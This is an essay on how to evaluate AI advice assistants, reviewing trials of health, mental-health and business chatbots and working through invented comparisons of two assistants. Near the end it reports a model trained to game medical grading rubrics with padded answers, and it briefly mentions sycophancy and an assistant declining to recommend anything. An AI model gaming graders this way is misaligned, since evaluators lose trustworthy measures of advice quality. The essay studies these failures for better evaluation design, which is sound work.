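Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, used a control group with no chatbot. They recruited 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress and gave half of them free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises and an AI agent trained in cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. The other half had to wait six months for access. Over that time, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. The women with access also slept better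 and missed less work.

This is about seven times the largest benefit consistent with the UK result (0.04), but the trials differed in much more than the quality of the advice. The Mexican women were in distress and wanted digital support. They used the app for about four hours on average, while the UK participants had a single 20-minute chat. The women who had to wait also knew they were missing something they had signed up for, which may have affected their answers. A third group given a chatbot for discussing hobbies would have shown how much of the benefit came from the therapeutic content.

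A trial can also compare one chatbot with another. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. Some participants prepared for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot that had minimal instructions, and others used one of two agents designed for the task. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the basic chatbot's and about as safe, and the agents' users more often felt prepared. These results help a developer choose a design, but because everyone had a chatbot, they can't show whether any of them was better than writing questions on paper. Participants also answered the survey straight after the conversation, so their answers can't show whether their appointments went better.

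The right length of follow-up depends on the advice. Two weeks might be enough to find out whether someone is sleeping better, but it is too short for most advice about changing career. Angelucci and colleagues surveyed the women after one, two and six months. In the first week, 82% of those with access used the app. By six months fewer than 10% did, yet the benefits lasted, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the drop in use that the app had failed. The researchers also randomly assigned some women to six months of access and others to three. The longer access increased use by 39% but brought no further benefit.

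### Good models and poor decisions

An evaluator can test advice about what to do next by measuring the decision itself instead of waiting for an outcome. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this with 1,298 UK adults and ten medical scenarios in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache while out with friends. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

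The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The 47% figure for the control group comes from The Decoder.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
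| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant names one afterwards | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 47% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. They mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with participants, but only about a third of participants then named one themselves. The larger drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

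Participants chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, compared with about 34% if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

The contrast between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy was lost in the conversations. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a model that lists six conditions has more chances to be right than a person who names one. The level-of-care results don't have this problem because everyone had to pick a single option. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, and participants were right 43.0% of the time across all four groups, with no reliable difference between those who used a model and those who didn't. This gap is smaller,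 but the result is still disappointing because people with GPT-4o could have been right about 65% of the time by giving it the full scenario and copying its answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

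In the most alarming example, two people described the student's headache to GPT-4o in similar words. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the general problem as very different answers to slight variations in the question. But only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a small difference in wording that is medically important. GPT-4o should have asked the first person about this. It should have recommended urgent care regardless, because both people had mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light.

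Tests without human participants would not have revealed these failures. On some scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of related medical exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it did well on different scenarios than they did. An evaluator who uses a model to play the user should therefore check the results against at least some real users.

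The participants were paid £2.25 to act out someone else's illness. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario includes and has a stronger reason to ask follow-up questions, although they may be too frightened or ill to describe it clearly. The study is strong evidence that users don't automatically benefit from a model's knowledge, but weaker evidence about how often real patients make mistakes.

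### Business advice and profits

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI advice made small businesses in Kenya more profitable. Half of the 640 entrepreneurs got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others got a business training guide.

The control group's guide served as a placebo. Earlier research had shown that such guides rarely help, and only one entrepreneur in the study mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business. The entrepreneurs reported their own revenue and profits, in four surveys over two months, so if only one group had received attention, it might have reported more progress because it felt it ought to. Giving the control group a guide made this less likely.

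The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue and profits. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups were about the same size, so these effects would average out to a gain of only 2.5%, which is easy to mistake for no effect. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than one found by searching through subgroups.

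Struggling and more successful entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to use different parts of it. According to Otis and colleagues, struggling entrepreneurs were especially likely to cut their prices and spend more on advertising. More successful ones found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

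The first kind of advice could do harm. Suppose a shopkeeper buys an item for 40 shillings and sells 100 a month at 50, for a profit of 1,000 shillings. If she cuts the price to 45, she has to sell 200 a month to make the same profit. If her assistant listed the price cut alongside four better ideas, an expert marking the whole answer might still give it a high score.

This explanation is more tentative than the difference in profits, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers, and entrepreneurs were not randomly assigned to particular suggestions. Still, it fits the Oxford study, where people got a mix of good and bad suggestions and couldn't tell them apart.

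### Evidence from medical records

Few studies observe what people do after getting advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews research on symptom checking and finds that the evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice or seek care comes largely from what they say they intend to do.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used hospital records instead. In June 2025, a public hospital in Sichuan, China, began sending a chatbot link to a random half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors. The analysis covers 11,666 visits. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Total spending didn't change.

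Both changes matched the chatbot's advice. It attached a warning to about 70% of its mentions of general medicines and about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers make their models cautious about medicines partly to avoid legal liability, whereas patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests.

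Patients opened the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link. If the link affected only those who opened it, the average effect of 4.6 percentage points implies an effect on users of about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.171), which is very large for one conversation before a nine-minute appointment. But the hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to use the tool, which may have made some who never opened it more hesitant about taking medicines. If this reduced prescriptions among non-users by 1 point, the estimated effect on users would fall to about 22 points. The average effect of offering access is more reliable because it doesn't depend on assuming that non-users were unaffected.

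Low take-up also makes a trial much more expensive. If only 17% of the people offered the assistant use it, the average effect is 17% as large as the effect on users, so the evaluator needs about 35 times as many people to detect it as they would if everyone used the assistant (1 ÷ 0.17²).

The records don't show whether the patients benefited. Doctors in China often overprescribe, so some patients may have avoided unnecessary medicines, but others may have gone without medicines they needed. Patients with access to the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but this could be chance, and they might have gone elsewhere. In a survey that only 13% of patients answered, those with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. Chen and colleagues don't claim that patients were better or worse off overall. Independent doctors could find out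 by reviewing a sample of the visits, without knowing which patients had the chatbot, and judging whether each prescription and test was appropriate.

### Which results depend on older models

The Kenyan trial used GPT-4 from 2023. The Oxford study collected its data between August and October 2024, and the UK trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Current models have far more medical knowledge and would probably get more of the Oxford scenarios right without a user, but it is much less clear that people using them would do better. If a user leaves out a symptom, a better model can fix that only through follow-up questions, and Hisada's tests suggest that recent models are still weak at those.

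No one seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford study with real users and current models yet, so its figures don't establish how well today's assistants perform. The trials in China and Mexico have more recent data, from 2025, but they tested specialised products in particular populations and didn't repeat the earlier designs. The Kenya and Oxford studies both support the broad finding that people struggle to pick the good suggestions from a list, so that finding is more likely to hold for newer models than any single percentage.

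Researchers can easily check whether the advice has changed by sending the original participants' messages to newer models, as Chen and colleagues did with six models. This can't show whether people would respond differently to the new advice, especially if the newer model asks questions the original participants never had a chance to answer.

### Why no difference in well-being doesn't mean bad advice

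Good advice could have produced the UK trial's result in several ways, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o gave poor advice.

The benefit may not have had time to appear. If the woman with the bad manager takes the advice to look for another job before she resigns, she will probably still be working for him three weeks later, and just as miserable. The measure may also have been too broad. Good advice about a sore knee should help the knee, but most of the well-being score measured other things. If the advice raised well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for one person in ten and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.03, which is within the trial's plausible range.

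Some good advice makes people feel worse, at least for a while. Somebody who follows advice to have a lump examined may spend the next fortnight worrying about the result. A man who is advised to apologise for missing his brother's wedding may feel ashamed when he does. Experiments on sycophancy suggest that people can also enjoy advice that harms their relationships.

Other people may already have known what to do, so the advice was right but added nothing. And advice doesn't help with some problems. A man whose rent takes two-thirds of his wages may get an excellent budget and still run out of money every month.

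### Designs that could tell the difference

To distinguish poor advice from a problem that advice can't fix, an evaluator needs to know what better advice would have achieved. Suppose a trial recruits people who are behind on their energy bills and may qualify for a hardship grant. One group gets no advice, one gets an assistant's advice and one talks to an experienced debt adviser. A fourth gets the assistant's advice and someone to help carry it out, for example by filling in the grant application. Six months later, the evaluator checks the energy companies' records to see who has paid off the debt. The table shows invented results for three possible situations where the assistant's advice makes no difference by itself.

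| Share who have paid off the debt | The assistant's advice is poor | The advice is good but hard to act on | Advice can't fix the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Assistant's advice | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Debt adviser's advice | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Assistant's advice and practical help | 30% | 45% | 30% |

A trial with only the first two groups couldn't tell these situations apart. The last column is still ambiguous, because the debt adviser may have given poor advice too. Adding a group that receives something very likely to work, such as money towards the debt, would show whether the problem can be fixed and whether the records would show the improvement.

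An evaluator shouldn't deliberately give people bad advice, but could give some people an assistant's own answers and others versions that experts have corrected. If the people who get corrected answers do better, the original advice was at least partly responsible for the others' worse outcomes. This works best when experts also rate the advice each person received and the evaluator records what the person did. If the trial finds no benefit, the evaluator can then tell whether the advice was poor, people didn't follow it, or following it didn't help.

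It would also help to ask people before the conversation what result would count as success. The woman with the bad manager might say, "A job I can stand by Christmas, without missing the rent." The evaluator can check at Christmas whether she has managed this, which is a much better test of career advice than a questionnaire about her sleep.

Measuring the outcome before the conversation as well as afterwards can greatly reduce the number of people a trial needs. A trial that measures well-being only at the end needs about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. In the UK trial, people's scores on different occasions had a correlation of at least 0.89. At 0.89, the variance of the change in a person's score is 2 × (1 − 0.89) = 0.22 times the variance of a single score, so a trial that compares changes needs about 345 people per group.

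For moral advice, the evaluator should also survey the other people involved. If an assistant persuades the man with the ageing mother to move her into a care home, his own well-being may improve because he no longer worries about her falling. It is at least as important whether his mother and sister are better off, and surveying only the person who asked for advice would not show this.

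## A worked evaluation of two assistants

Trials that follow people for months are expensive, so most evaluators will rely on a shorter test in which people make decisions with known right answers. This section works through one such test. Assistants A and B and all their results are invented.

The evaluator has 500 practical questions, each with two options. Participants choose an option, get advice from either assistant A or assistant B at random, and choose again. Half of their first answers are right.

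Asked whether to spend £600 repairing an old boiler, A replies, "Replace it. You'll save £412 a year." B replies, "Probably replace it if you're staying a few more years, since a new one might save you £150 to £400 a year. Do you expect to move soon?" Participants have a sheet of facts so they can answer B's questions.

The table counts people as following advice only if the advice differed from their first answer. It assumes that people who already agreed with the advice kept their answer.

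| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 70% | 72% |
| People follow right advice | 90% | 80% |
| People follow wrong advice | 85% | 50% |
| Total uptake | 88.5% | 71.6% |
| Follow gap | 5 points | 30 points |
| Mistakes corrected per 1,000 decisions | 315 | 288 |
| Mistakes caused per 1,000 decisions | 128 | 70 |
| Final accuracy | 68.8% | 71.8% |

A has much higher uptake than B, but people make better decisions with B. Per 1,000 decisions, A corrects 27 more mistakes than B but also causes 58 more.

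If A were also right 72% of the time, its users would reach 70.5%, so a little over half of B's three-point lead could come from its slightly better advice. The rest comes from B's users rejecting more of its mistakes. Neither group did better than it would have by copying every answer (70% for A and 72% for B), which is the minimum that Guo and colleagues would expect of a person and an AI that work well together.

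### When A would be the better choice

When A is right, 95% of its users end up right, and when it is wrong, 7.5% do. If A is right a share *a* of the time and people follow it as before, their final accuracy is:

0.95a + 0.075(1 − a) = 0.075 + 0.875a

This equals B's 71.8% when *a* is about 73.5%, so A needs to improve by only 3.5 points to match B. If A were right 90% of the time, its users would reach 86.3%, far above B's, even though its follow gap would still be only 5 points. The general reason is that people's accuracy approaches an AI's own as they follow it more, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains.

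If A were right 73.5% of the time, it would still cause about 113 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, compared with B's 70. If causing a mistake is twice as bad as correcting one is good, A has to be right about 77% of the time to match B.

### How many decisions the evaluator needs

To compare two rates, p and q, the evaluator needs roughly this many decisions for each assistant:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

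The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance). For final accuracy:

n = 7.85 × (0.688 × 0.312 + 0.718 × 0.282) ÷ 0.0305² ≈ 3,500

The same formula gives about 25 for the difference in following wrong advice (85% versus 50%). This difference is more than eleven times as large, and the number needed falls with the square of the difference.

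In each of those 25 decisions, a person with the right first answer must have received wrong advice. That happens in only about 14% of decisions with B (0.28 × 0.5), so the evaluator has to collect around 180 decisions to get 25. Comparing the two follow gaps takes about 80 decisions with right advice and 80 with wrong advice for each assistant, again counting only those in which the advice differed from the first answer. A small study can therefore show that people reject B's mistakes more often without showing that they decide better with B. Mishra and colleagues calculated that their used-car experiment, with 3,840 decisions, had an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of 3.7 points, so it could easily have missed a lead as small as B's.

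These numbers assume that every decision is independent. But if one person makes ten decisions, a careless participant may be careless ten times, and the tenth answer adds less information than an answer from somebody new. *GYROval* (2026) describes the mistake of counting such answers as independent, which statisticians call pseudoreplication. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the correction, which is to multiply the sample size by:

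1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. ρ is usually between 0 and 0.2. With ten decisions per person and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the evaluator needs about 6,700 decisions per assistant, from 670 people instead of 350.

In the used-car experiment, accuracy varied a lot between cars but hardly varied between participants beyond what chance would produce. Having thousands of people answer the same 20 questions would therefore reveal little about accuracy on other questions. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all the questions like them.

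B's lead over A in accuracy (72% against 70%) is especially uncertain, because with 500 questions each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. Giving both assistants the same questions reduces the uncertainty in the difference, because some questions are hard for both. Even so, Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that detecting a difference of 3 points takes nearly 1,000 questions under fairly favourable assumptions. If the two assistants were really equally accurate, at 71%, B's users would still do better, but by only about 1.5 points.

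### Adding moral questions

Suppose the evaluator adds 50 moral dilemmas, including the one about the care home. Every dilemma has a version told by each person in the dispute, and a panel of 20 people has judged what should happen. The panel is closely divided on 20 of the dilemmas.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Met a minimum standard (no deceit or serious harm) | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Took the side of whoever was asking | 20 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
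| Sounded certain when the panel was divided | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Made no recommendation | 0 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Users who could give a good argument against their own decision | 35% | 60% |

The evaluator should report these results in their own table, without adding them up. B looks better on the second, third and fifth rows, but the fourth is harder to judge. If most of B's 18 refusals to recommend anything were on dilemmas that divided the panel, B may have been sensibly cautious. If they were spread evenly across the dilemmas, B was probably avoiding the question, which is little help to a man who has to give the care home his decision tomorrow.

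The perfect scores in the first row are weaker evidence than they look. An assistant that gives seriously bad advice in nearly 6% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of getting through 50 without a failure. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*, a real comparison of five chatbots on 61 health questions, had the same problem. It detected no overall difference in safety, but notes that this doesn't establish that the chatbots are equally safe.

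A single accuracy figure would distort the comparison more. Suppose the evaluator counted an answer as right if it matched the panel's majority. A matches the majority in 38 of the 50 dilemmas. B matches it in 25 of the 32 where it takes a side, a slightly higher rate, but gets no credit for the other 18. With the 500 practical questions included, A has 388 right answers out of 550 (70.5%) and B has 385 (70.0%). A would overtake B because B declined to take a side in those 18 dilemmas.

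### Why an average would choose the wrong assistant

Averaging total uptake, the accuracy of the advice and final accuracy into one score would rank A above B, 75.8 to 71.8, even though A leaves people worse off. This happens because uptake also rises when people follow wrong advice.

The average would also give B's developer a reason to make B worse. If B dropped its ranges and questions, and people followed it as readily as they follow A, its average would rise from 71.8 to 77.0, but its users' final accuracy would fall from 71.8% to 70.5%.

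Averaging over all the questions can hide just as much. Suppose a fifth of them are high-stakes, such as whether to stop taking a medicine.

| | A's advice is right | B's advice is right | People are right with A | People are right with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes (400 questions) | 75% | 74% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| High stakes (100 questions) | 50% | 64% | 51.3% | 66.6% |
| All | 70% | 72% | 68.8% | 71.8% |

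B outperforms A only on the high-stakes questions, where A's users do barely better than they would have without an assistant. On the other questions, users do equally well with either assistant.

Rubrics that add up points have the same weakness, because an answer can miss the most important thing and make up for it with many minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to score well on medical rubrics of this kind. Its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to test whether an answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

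Length doesn't fully explain the lost quality. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't restore it, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that answers from one family of models scored no higher than another's despite being more than twice as long. Graders seem to reward the number of criteria an answer covers, and adding unrequested material is an easy way to cover more. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. A language model judged the answers in these tests, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the effects.

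A developer could game any of the other measures too, deliberately or just by training on them.

| Measure | How to raise it without giving better advice | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the advice | Train on the published questions | Keep some questions secret |
| Total uptake | Sound certain, or invent exact figures | Report it, but give no credit for it |
| Follow gap | Recruit participants who already know most of the answers | Report unaided accuracy, and recruit people like the real users |
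| Final accuracy | Choose questions that the assistant finds easy and people find hard | Have somebody independent choose the questions |
| Credit for asking questions | Ask about everything | Give credit only if the reply could change the advice |
| Consistency on moral questions | Give everyone the same bland answer | Change an important fact and check that the advice changes |

### What to report

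The report should give final accuracy, unaided accuracy and the rates of following right and wrong advice, separately for each level of stakes and type of question. Splitting the results makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent comparisons at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% even if the assistants are identical. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, applies standard corrections for this to every comparison, including those an evaluator might not want to publish.

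Readers also need to know what counted as a right answer and who decided. If the experts disagreed about 40 of the 500 practical questions, those questions could easily account for B's ten-question lead in accuracy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, asks evaluators to state how far human graders agreed and whether anyone compared a model grader with humans. Both requirements make as much sense for evaluations of advice.

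*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) provides a 12-item checklist that covers the exact model, the dates, the prompts, the reference standard, the sample size and any harmful answers. It doesn't cover randomised trials, so an evaluator who randomly assigns people to A or B should also follow the usual guidelines for those. Published results often lack basic details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined over 100,000 published results for AI models and found that 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them.

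Finally, the evaluator should publish a rule for weighing conflicting measures before collecting any data. Researchers haven't settled on one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies and found no consensus on how to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Leaving such choices until afterwards can even reverse a result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates. The results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other, depending on choices such as the model and the prompt.

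For A and B, the rule might be:

1. Reject an assistant if it fails the minimum standard on moral questions, or if it doesn't raise accuracy on high-stakes questions by at least 5 points.
2. Of those that remain, choose the one with the higher final accuracy.
3. If the difference in final accuracy could be due to chance, choose the one that causes fewer mistakes.

A fails the first step because its users get 51.3% of the high-stakes questions right, compared with 50% without advice. The evaluator should also state what would change the conclusion, such as a new version of A that raises high-stakes accuracy to at least 55% and is right more than 73.5% of the time overall. Without a rule fixed in advance, A's developer could call it the better adviser by pointing to its higher uptake and its one-point lead on low-stakes questions.
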